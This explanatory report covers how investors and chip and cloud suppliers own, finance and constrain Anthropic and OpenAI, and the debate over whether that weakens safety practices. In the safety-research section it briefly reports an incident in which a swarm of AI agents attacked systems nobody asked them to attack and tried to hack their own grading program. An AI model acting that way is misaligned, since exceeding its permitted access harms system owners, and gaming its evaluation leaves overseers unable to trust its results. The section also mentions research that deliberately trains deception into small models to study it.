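# How investors and corporate partners shape safety practices and the concentration of talent in AI companies

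## Who owns, funds and supplies the leading AI companies

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Training these models and running them for customers takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and only a handful of firms can provide the chips, data centres or money on that scale. Some leading developers, such as Google DeepMind, are therefore part of a large technology firm. Others, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, are separate companies that rely on several such firms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each own part of Anthropic, rent computing capacity to it, resell its models and sell rival models. They are strategic investors, meaning investors that are also suppliers, customers or competitors of the company they invest in.

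Observers disagree about how these ties affect safety, meaning the testing, safeguards and restraint a company applies to models that could cause serious harm. Some argue that outside money weakens those practices. Others reply that without it, safety researchers would have no frontier models to study. A third group thinks competition between the companies matters more than who owns them, and a fourth worries mostly about market power, including the power to gather the best researchers in a few firms. All of these arguments depend on facts about ownership and debt that the companies mostly kept private until the autumn of 2026. Anthropic then sold shares to the public for the first time, and US securities rules required it to publish many of its contracts. OpenAI has postponed its own listing, so its finances remain much less clear.

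### The kinds of tie

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the document that every company must give to buyers of newly listed shares, describes both voting and non-voting stock. The public buys Class A stock, which carries a claim on profits and one vote per share. Strategic partners mostly hold Class N, which has the same economic rights but no ordinary voting rights. Class N generally converts to Class A when its holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer gets voting rights that the partner did not have.

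Amazon put much of its early money into Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares on agreed terms. The lender is a creditor until the note converts. Because conversion adds to the lender's stake, these contracts often cap that stake.

Other ties involve no ownership. A compute contract is a long-term commitment to buy chips or cloud computing capacity. A revenue share gives a partner a percentage of sales, and a technology licence lets a partner use a company's models or methods in its own products. Milestone financing is money that an investor promises in advance and releases when the company meets a condition, such as reaching a revenue target or taking delivery of a certain quantity of chips.

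Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legal form gives directors legal protection if they accept lower profits for the sake of the stated purpose, but it does not specify how to weigh the three considerations. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance them. Each company's charter sets out who appoints its directors.

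### How the companies came to need their backers

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010. Since then DeepMind has had one owner and one main source of chips. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, partly out of fear that Google would dominate the field, and soon needed more computing power than donations would buy. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. According to Fortune, the partnership gave Microsoft extensive rights over OpenAI's work in return for expensive cloud computing, and restricted OpenAI's freedom to raise money elsewhere for the next six years.

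Anthropic is a spin-out from OpenAI, started in 2021 by Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues who left to do similar work. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round. Most of the second, in 2022, came from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which invested about $500 million and collapsed that November. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the stake in 2024. By then Google and Amazon had become the main backers. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) puts Amazon's first instalments, from 2023 on, at about $8 billion. In late 2025, Microsoft committed $5 billion and the chip designer Nvidia committed $10 billion.

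Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. SpaceX, the rocket company Musk also runs, absorbed xAI in early 2026 and went public that June, raising $75 billion before the underwriters' option, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

### Ownership in December 2026

| Company | Principal owners | How firm the figures are |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, both non-voting; founders, staff, funds and the public hold the rest | Final prospectus, November 2026 |
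| OpenAI | Microsoft about 27% and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation about 26% in October 2025, probably less now; SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia also hold stakes | No public filing by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent, owns all of it | Firm |
| Meta | Public shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of votes through shares with ten votes each | Firm on the mechanism |
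| xAI | SpaceX owns it; Elon Musk controls SpaceX | Firm on the chain of ownership |
| DeepSeek (China) | Founder Liang Wenfeng, who funded it from the hedge fund High-Flyer | Little disclosure |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Founders and investors; the cloud company Alibaba reported about 36% in 2024 | Later rounds have probably diluted Alibaba |

The Anthropic percentages come from the final prospectus, which *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarised on the first day of trading. At the offer price of $83 a share, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's 1.77 billion about $147 billion. Together, the two companies had paid in roughly $51 billion.

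Amazon's stake would rise from 14.6% to 23.6% if all its remaining notes converted into shares. They have not converted because its contract stops conversion once the stake passes 12%, a cap that Amazon can waive but chose not to. The 14.6% figure may, however, overstate Amazon's current position. If its 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the total, Anthropic has about 13.3 billion shares outstanding, worth some $1.1 trillion, but the usual valuation of the company at listing was $1.5 trillion. The higher figure presumably includes options, notes and other claims that have yet to become shares. On that basis, Amazon's current holding is closer to 11%, which may also explain how it can hold 14.6% of outstanding shares under a 12% cap.

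Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold about $26 billion of Class N stock at the same price to seven technology firms: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Anthropic (2026) put the combined gross proceeds of the offering and this sale at about $119.5 billion. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, traced $12.5 billion of the $26 billion to financing that Google and AMD had already promised on conditions. Google paid about $10 billion immediately, and the amount Anthropic could still request from it fell from $20 billion to $10 billion.

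OpenAI's ownership is harder to determine, although its position in October 2025 is well established. That month it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation, and Microsoft held about 27%, then worth around $135 billion. Four months later, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment ($50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank) at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. The round closed at $122 billion, valuing OpenAI at $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

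If all $122 billion bought new shares, earlier owners' percentages fell to 730/852, or about 86%, of what they had been. Microsoft's stake would drop from 27% to about 23%, and the Foundation's from 26% to about 22%. But $35 billion of Amazon's investment arrives only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone. Without that $35 billion, Microsoft would hold about 24% and the Foundation about 23%.

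Microsoft's reports do not show the fall in its OpenAI stake. Its annual report for the year to June 2026 still gives 27%, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP, which pairs that figure with the $135 billion valuation from October 2025. The percentage may also be out of date. Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) notes that Microsoft invested in the 2026 round, which would have reduced the dilution. But keeping its stake at 27% would have cost about $33 billion, and Microsoft's total funding commitment to OpenAI since 2019 is $13 billion.

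Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation each own roughly a quarter of OpenAI, which is about as precise as the evidence allows. Longport's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* reported exact stakes from a spreadsheet that circulated in April 2026, with Microsoft at 26.79%, the Foundation at 25.8%, SoftBank at 11.66%, Amazon at 4.66% and Nvidia at 3.47%. Parameter observed that somebody appears to have compiled the spreadsheet from public filings and private share sales. Amazon's figure is also odd, because at an $852 billion valuation, the $15 billion that Amazon owed without conditions would buy 1.8%, and the full $50 billion would buy 5.9%. The Foundation also holds rights to further shares, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) valued at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, on top of $140.2 billion in equity.

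OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft have become less restrictive. Under the October 2025 deal, Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 but gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud computing. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A further change in April 2026 allowed OpenAI to work with Amazon's cloud.

This investment has led to common ownership, in which one investor holds stakes in several competing companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google owns part of Anthropic and all of DeepMind.

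### What the companies have promised to buy

Investors that also supply AI companies are tied to them by contracts as well as shares, and the contracts may matter more to a supplier. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tallied signed contracts for AI computing power and found that OpenAI had committed to $730.4 billion and Anthropic to $671.5 billion. Microsoft, the third-largest buyer, had committed to $70.9 billion. These are face values and include contracts that set only an upper limit, so the totals are well above what OpenAI and Anthropic are unconditionally required to pay.

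Anthropic's firm obligations are now public. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, set out the minimums:

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

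Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, and if it spends less than it committed to with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, though with Microsoft it can also cancel blocks of capacity that never arrive. The suppliers must deliver the capacity before they can collect payment. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure commitments totaled $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion was due within twelve months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, and it spent 58% of that on compute and infrastructure.

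Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion renting Nvidia chips from a direct rival, SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that now houses xAI, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The payments reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. After the initial terms end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

OpenAI's terms with its suppliers are mostly undisclosed. Its largest commitments are $250 billion to Microsoft and about $300 billion to Oracle. At least once, a supplier has given OpenAI shares in return for its business. The Information's *OpenAI to Spend More Than $20 Billion on Cerebras Chips* reported that OpenAI would receive a stake in the chipmaker Cerebras as part of the purchase.

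Even what companies disclose about these relationships is incomplete. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its partners had filed that year and counted eighteen ties, but both sides named the relationship in only four cases. The prospectus does not mention Akamai, a cloud company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same set of notes differed by $15.7 billion.

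### One circle, with numbers

Critics call these arrangements circular because a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends the money with the supplier. Amazon and Anthropic are a good example because both the investment and the spending are visible.

In April 2026 Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred shares, and Anthropic signed a contract to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. That minimum averages $11 billion a year, so Amazon's $5 billion covers a little over five months of it. Amazon books Anthropic's payments as cloud revenue as it delivers the capacity.

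Other investors bid up Anthropic's shares, raising the company's implied value from $380 billion in February to $965 billion by early June. Accounting rules let Amazon record the rise in its stake's value as profit without selling any shares. Amazon marked up its Anthropic stock by $50.5 billion in the second quarter, and over the first nine months of 2026 it booked $62.9 billion of gains on private investments, mostly from Anthropic. Many customers also buy Claude, Anthropic's model, through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts, and the cloud company keeps a fee. These sales brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year.

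Less of this money now circulates from cloud companies to Anthropic and back. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's costs for computing capacity and infrastructure were roughly double its revenue, so investors, including cloud companies, were covering at least half of them. In the first half of 2026, those costs were 55% of revenue. Amazon's investment to date, about $18 billion, would cover a sixth of the $110 billion minimum, and the rest has to come from customers and other shareholders.

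This circular arrangement ties the supplier's sales and the value of its stake to the growth of one customer. Amazon's $110 billion contract equals about 19% of its cloud division's order backlog. Microsoft has gone further with OpenAI. It had paid in $11.9 billion by June 2026 and took $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in that financial year alone. In the following quarter, that revenue was $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total sales, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. Microsoft also makes a paper profit when its share of OpenAI shrinks, provided that OpenAI's value rises faster. A commentary on Microsoft's March 2026 accounts, reposted on bubbles.town, attributed most of a $5.9 billion net gain to dilution. Microsoft (2026) also reported a $3.2 billion gain for the quarter to June on its stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival.

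Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips and leases equipment to Anthropic, has the most circular financing arrangement of all. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the filed contract does not let Anthropic draw any of that money in cash. Interest is 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach, and Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter. At the lower rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent grows to about $1.09 billion in a year.

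Outside lenders also help finance the chips Anthropic uses. Epoch AI described a separate company that borrows $34.5 billion from investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo, buys racks of Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, an Anthropic supplier, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, so it would bear much of the loss if Anthropic stopped paying.

### What a supplier can hold back

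Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock in Anthropic, but their contracts give them other ways to influence the company. Google can defer part of its promised financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets for the preceding twelve months, which Anthropic says it has historically exceeded. Amazon provides its remaining $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, and AMD's remaining money likewise depends on the delivery and deployment of its chips. Amazon can also recover some older loans by deducting them from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

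Access to chips can be conditional. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of new capacity from 2027. Tom's Hardware reported that, according to Broadcom's filing on the deal, Anthropic's use of that capacity depends on its continued commercial performance. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that the cloud firms may put their own needs first, or those of competitors they have invested in. It says that these partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that it may be unable to foresee or contain the resulting conflicts.

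Zinner points out that none of this shows a supplier has ever used such a right to pressure Anthropic. A prospectus also has to list what could go wrong. The conditions made public concern revenue, capacity and the deployment of chips, but the exact revenue targets and capacity thresholds are blacked out. If these terms affect safety at all, they probably do so indirectly. A company that delayed a model for further testing would not break any of the conditions described here, but it might sell less, which could put a payment or an allocation of chips at risk.

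That risk is probably smaller for money than for chips. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 and expected to keep about $117 billion more from the share sales, so it could keep operating if $5 billion from Amazon arrived late. Replacing several gigawatts of Google's chips at short notice would be far harder, since few other firms could supply that much capacity.

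## The view that outside money weakens a company's safety commitments

On this view, investors can weaken a company's safety practices without objecting to them. Their money comes with conditions that reward growth, and testing and delay are more expensive for a company that has to grow quickly. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley saw this as members of OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. Both directors then left. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) argued that a private company cannot reliably govern itself under pressure from profit incentives, and that OpenAI had failed to do so despite its unusual structure. They wanted governments to regulate instead.

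Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, makes the case in more detail. Its signers include ten former OpenAI employees, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. The signers accept that a commercial company could in principle build advanced AI responsibly, but they object that OpenAI proposed, under commercial pressure, to drop safeguards it had adopted specifically to withstand that pressure.

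The argument has five steps:

1. Training frontier models costs more than donors will give.
2. The company turns to investors, who set terms.
3. The terms create deadlines and growth targets.
4. Staff, whom the company pays partly in shares, come to want the same growth.
5. Safeguards that cost revenue become harder to keep.

### Why corporate law scholars expect drift

Hart and Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to drop their social commitments even when many shareholders share them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains the mechanism with a takeover bid. Suppose a bidder offers $10 a share above the market price because it plans to scrap a costly environmental safeguard. One shareholder would pay $1,000 to prevent the damage, but has only a one in ten thousand chance of deciding the outcome,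 so refusing is worth ten cents to that shareholder and accepting is worth $10. Nearly everyone sells, and directors who expect this scrap the safeguard themselves to keep their jobs. Many directors also believe, mistakenly in Hart and Zingales's opinion, that the law requires them to maximise share value.

OpenAI and Anthropic have defences against this version of drift. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors can weigh more than the price when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Twitter as a contrasting example in the Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). He said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders.

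The law review chapter argues that the danger comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold large equity stakes and whom the company cannot replace. Employees on fixed salaries and suppliers awaiting payment generally want the company to be stable, but owning shares gives them a reason to favour riskier and more profitable choices. Superstakeholders also have far more leverage than ordinary shareholders because they can withhold their labour or their computers. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. On this account, the two companies tried to restrain shareholders but not superstakeholders, who are more dangerous.

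The chapter appeared when both companies were private, but Anthropic has since gone public. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School predicted that the share price will react to safety decisions that hurt profits, and that investors will then have reasons to pressure the company.

### OpenAI and the capped profit

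OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations as a non-profit. Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, was nearly eight times that, so the first step of the argument is hard to dispute, but it depends on OpenAI's decision to compete at the frontier. In its charter, OpenAI says it must work at the cutting edge to have influence, but also promises to stop competing and help if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can act largely on its own and do most paid work better than people. The letter's signers conclude that needing money to stay in the race cannot by itself justify giving up safeguards, because OpenAI's purpose is for AGI to go well, whoever builds it.

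OpenAI's 2019 structure was meant to raise money from investors without giving them final control. The non-profit's board controlled a new for-profit subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the charter ahead of their financial interests, and only a minority of directors could hold a stake. Investors' returns were capped at a fixed multiple of their investment, up to one hundred times, and the non-profit would own everything above that. An investor who put in $10 million under a hundredfold cap could collect up to $1 billion. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became so valuable that, in its founders' view, no group of investors should own the proceeds. It also gave investors less reason to take risks in pursuit of that outcome. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that the structure, including the cap, kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission.

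In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, about fifty times all the donations it had received. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured into a more conventional company whose investors could own shares without caps on profit. In a court filing quoted in a letter, OpenAI confirmed that investors had insisted on terms that released them from some funding commitments, or let them take their money back with interest, if it failed to "simplify its capital structure."

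This is the best evidence for the second step, but it supports a weaker conclusion than critics sometimes draw. Simplifying the capital structure meant removing the caps, but it did not obviously require the non-profit to give up control, and the signers pointed out that OpenAI had never explained the connection. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the non-profit's control, saying that the existing structure kept its board from directly considering "the interests of those who would finance the mission." In May 2025 it reversed that part of the plan but made clear that it would still remove the caps. After the two attorneys general investigated, OpenAI removed the caps and left the non-profit with the power to appoint directors. Investors put in another $122 billion the following year, which suggests they had cared much more about the caps than about who appointed the board.

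Losing the caps may or may not have cost the non-profit money, depending on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Let V be that total, and let C be the most that investors and staff could have collected under the caps. Under the old terms, the non-profit would have received V − C once V passed C. Under the new terms it held 26% of the company, which would entitle it to 0.26V. The old terms are therefore better for the non-profit if V is more than about 1.35 times C. If V is below C, the old terms are much worse, since reports in 2023 put the non-profit's ordinary stake at about 2%. This calculation ignores later dilution and the non-profit's right to extra shares. Outsiders also cannot work out C, because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps. Still, it is clear enough that the non-profit gained in ordinary outcomes but gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI's payouts were extremely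 large.

### Deadlines and growth targets

The 2024 funding term set a deadline, and Amazon's conditional $35 billion gives OpenAI a reason to hurry to go public or reach a technological milestone. Google's revenue targets put little pressure on Anthropic as long as it exceeds them, so they would matter most after a bad year.

Even OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, receives additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that this could bias the Foundation towards speed when it decides whether a model is safe to release. A tenfold rise over fifteen years is about 17% a year, which is modest by the industry's recent standards. The Foundation's existing stake, worth $130 billion at the restructuring, probably gives it a stronger reason to want growth than the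 additional shares do.

### Staff with shares

Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, bought shares from OpenAI employees in February 2024 at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The sums at Anthropic are now much larger. NPR put the combined equity of its 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders, who hold more than $20 billion apiece, the average for the other employees is at most about $17 million.

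It is harder to show that owning shares changes what people want. When most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal, they stood to lose a great deal of money, since investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares. They may also have trusted Altman, or thought the board had acted badly. The law review chapter calls its own account of the episode speculation. Ten of the letter's signers had worked at OpenAI, so working there does not make everyone favour growth. But all ten had left by the time they signed, and a company's staff can drift towards favouring growth because people leave as well as because they change their minds. Tallarita imagines a dispute over whether to delay a powerful model by a couple of months for extra tests, in which founders and employees "basically ally" against Anthropic's trustees.

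If shares are the problem, companies could in theory pay for labour and computing power differently. The chapter considers staff shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals, bonds that a company need not repay if it meets social goals, and cheap debt that turns into equity if the founders abandon their mission. All three look difficult to put into practice. Somebody has to measure safety, and some dangers may appear only decades after a three-year share award has paid out. The bonds need buyers who will accept a lower return for the sake of the mission, and few of the funds that finance start-ups will do so.

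### From structure to safeguards

The argument is weakest in its last step, from changes in financial structure to weaker safety practices. OpenAI's history shows clearly that investors' terms changed its financial structure. The signers offer separate evidence that its safety practices slipped, including reports of shortened testing and a broken promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team. All of that happened before the 2025 restructuring, while the profit caps and full non-profit control were still in place. Supporters of the view can reply that commercial pressure was already weakening safety despite that structure. But if the structure gave so little protection, weakening it may not have changed much. Competition from other companies could also explain all of the signers' evidence.

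Critics often cite OpenAI's mission statement as further proof. Gioino traced its wording through the annual tax filings:

| Tax years | On safety | On profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | "help the world build safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2020 | Same words, without an earlier promise to share plans openly | Unchanged |
| 2021 | "responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Unchanged |
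| 2022–2023 | AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Unchanged |
| 2024 | Nothing | Nothing |

Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the last change, considers it an explicit signal that OpenAI ranks profit above safety, and expects it to make the company's boards harder to hold to account. But the new wording, "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", was in OpenAI's articles of incorporation by April 2020, before the investors' terms existed. The 2024 filing brought a tax form into line with that legal purpose, which never contained the word "safely". The removal of the phrase about financial return is more telling, because by then OpenAI had investors who could demand their money back.

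### Whether the non-profit still controls OpenAI

OpenAI responds that it kept the safeguard that matters, which is non-profit control. When the restructuring closed, its chair, Bret Taylor, said that the non-profit "remains in control of the for-profit", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model release. Not for Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan but said it still conflicted with OpenAI's charitable mission.

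The letter's organisers doubt that the Foundation will use these powers. All but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, so the people meant to overrule the company are mostly the people running it. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen goes further, calling the non-profit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. His criticism overlooks November 2023, when the non-profit's board used its greatest power and then had to back down.

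Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, draw the opposite lesson from that episode. They agree that such boards may do too little, but argue that they may also defeat their own purpose by doing too much. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would end sales through the company's Israeli licensee. After a long fight, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling permanently. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board did something similar in 2023, since some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to found competitors. Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have ever given such guardians power over investors, too few to show which failure is more common.

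Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues, in an abstract posted on LexBlog, that OpenAI's new legal form protects the wrong decisions. Because OpenAI started with a mission, legal protection meant for directors who give up profit now covers directors who give up some of the mission. Goldblatt also doubts that formal powers can guard against steady commercial pressure, which may never produce a single decision for anyone to veto. But one of Goldblatt's comparisons counts against the view that investors' money is decisive. Anthropic and OpenAI both depended on large investors, yet in a February 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense, Anthropic accepted grave commercial risk to resist the government's demands, while OpenAI did not visibly resist. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader.

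### What the view predicts

If outside money weakens safety, companies will probably drop their most expensive safeguards first. Publishing a report on a model's dangers costs a company little, but delaying the model's release by three months may cost it billions in sales. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly". The number of safety documents a company publishes is therefore poor evidence of whether outside money has weakened its safety commitments.

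If this view is right, companies will also loosen their commitments around funding rounds, share listings and missed revenue targets, and OpenAI will try to relax its agreements with the attorneys general if they get in the way of a listing. The test at Anthropic is whether it keeps the promise Dario Amodei made on the day of its listing, that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence in its systems and would not bend to business pressure. If Anthropic delayed a profitable model for a long time and kept to the delay while its share price fell, that would be strong evidence against the view. It would also be strong evidence against it if OpenAI's committee halted an important release and the decision stood.

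Not for Private Gain proposed signs to look for at OpenAI within a year of its restructuring, including full-time staff for the Safety and Security Committee, a Foundation chief executive other than Altman, and a new Foundation director with relevant expertise who does not also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation did none of these things, it would be much as the critics expect.

The view also implies that companies less dependent on outside investors should find costly safeguards easier to keep. DeepSeek's founder funds it from a hedge fund's profits, and Google DeepMind relies on its parent company for money, so neither has to satisfy outside investors in the way that OpenAI and Anthropic do. If DeepSeek's and Google DeepMind's safety practices are no better, investors' terms cannot be the main reason that companies weaken their commitments.

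## The view that safety research needs commercial funding

Defenders of commercial funding, like its critics, start from the fact that donors will not pay for frontier models. When OpenAI (2019) announced its for-profit arm, its leaders wrote that they would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff, and that no legal structure they knew of would let them raise it and still serve their mission. According to OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, they estimated at the time that they would need about $10 billion, roughly 77 times everything OpenAI raised in donations. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called Microsoft's first $1 billion petty cash by comparison.

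OpenAI's leaders wanted commercial funding to build AGI, while Anthropic's founders argued that safety research also depended on it. Their case, set out in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) and Dario Amodei's later essays, is that the most serious safety problems appear only in the strongest models, and that only a successful business can buy enough computing power to study them. They also argue that a careful company at the frontier sets standards that its rivals copy, and that customers reward this care because they want reliable products.

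### Do the worst problems need the strongest models?

In 2023 Anthropic gave several reasons for thinking that safety research needs large, capable models. Some dangers, such as a model that successfully deceives people, may arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also need a capable model to work. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit a list of written principles, and in debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Researchers need to know how such methods change as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it.

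Events since then mostly support this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compared studying the models of 2023 to doing human psychology on bacteria, and described current models as a "gold mine of insight". He pointed to a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei did not think the models of 2023 could have acted coherently enough to do anything similar.

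But his comparison makes Anthropic's early history harder to defend. If the 2023 models were bacteria, the company spent its first years racing to build models from which researchers could learn little about the worst risks. A defender would say that Anthropic needed to have its methods and team in place before dangerous models arrived.

The claim that safety research needs commercial funding would be false if findings from small models carried over reliably to large ones. Anthropic has partly bet that they do. Its interpretability research, which tries to work out what neural networks compute, began with image models and small language models. In 2023 the company also planned to train traits such as deception into small models to study them safely. It ruled out doing this with models capable of serious harm, so at least one kind of experiment on the worst dangers was never meant for frontier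 models.

Needing access to a frontier model is also different from needing to own one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic has since promised outside evaluators access much like an employee's. If such arrangements gave researchers enough freedom, the first claim would justify putting safety researchers inside existing companies, but not founding another one. Anthropic's founders thought safety research needed an institution that could both handle large models and put safety first.

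### Who pays for the computing power

Until recently, investors paid for most of Anthropic's computing power. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the prospectus, shows that the company spent $10.56 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in 2023 and $1.60 in 2025. Investors covered the difference because they expected the revenue to come later.

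In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. On those figures, the company reached the frontier on a surprisingly small amount of outside money, about $10 billion, which is what OpenAI's leaders had guessed in 2019.

In 2023 Anthropic itself remarked that training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, both of which governments paid for. So the second claim was, at least then, about what governments were willing to fund rather than what they could afford. It would fail if a publicly funded laboratory trained a model near the frontier, or if safety experiments turned out to need only a small fraction of a company's chips.

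The second possibility looks unlikely if safety research gets close to the share its advocates ask for. OpenAI once promised its safety team a fifth of its computing power. A fifth of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 would be about $1.6 billion, twelve times all the donations OpenAI has ever received. But a company that can afford the chips may still use them for something else, as OpenAI's broken promise suggests.

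### Who writes the papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. In every row below except the first, they credited each institution only for its share of a paper's authors.

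| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 383 | 795 |
| Safety and reliability as a share of generative AI papers | 16% | 12% |
| Average citations per generative AI paper, on any subject | 78 | 22 |
| Share of generative AI papers on high-risk uses and harms | 4% | 6% |
| Papers on misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 |

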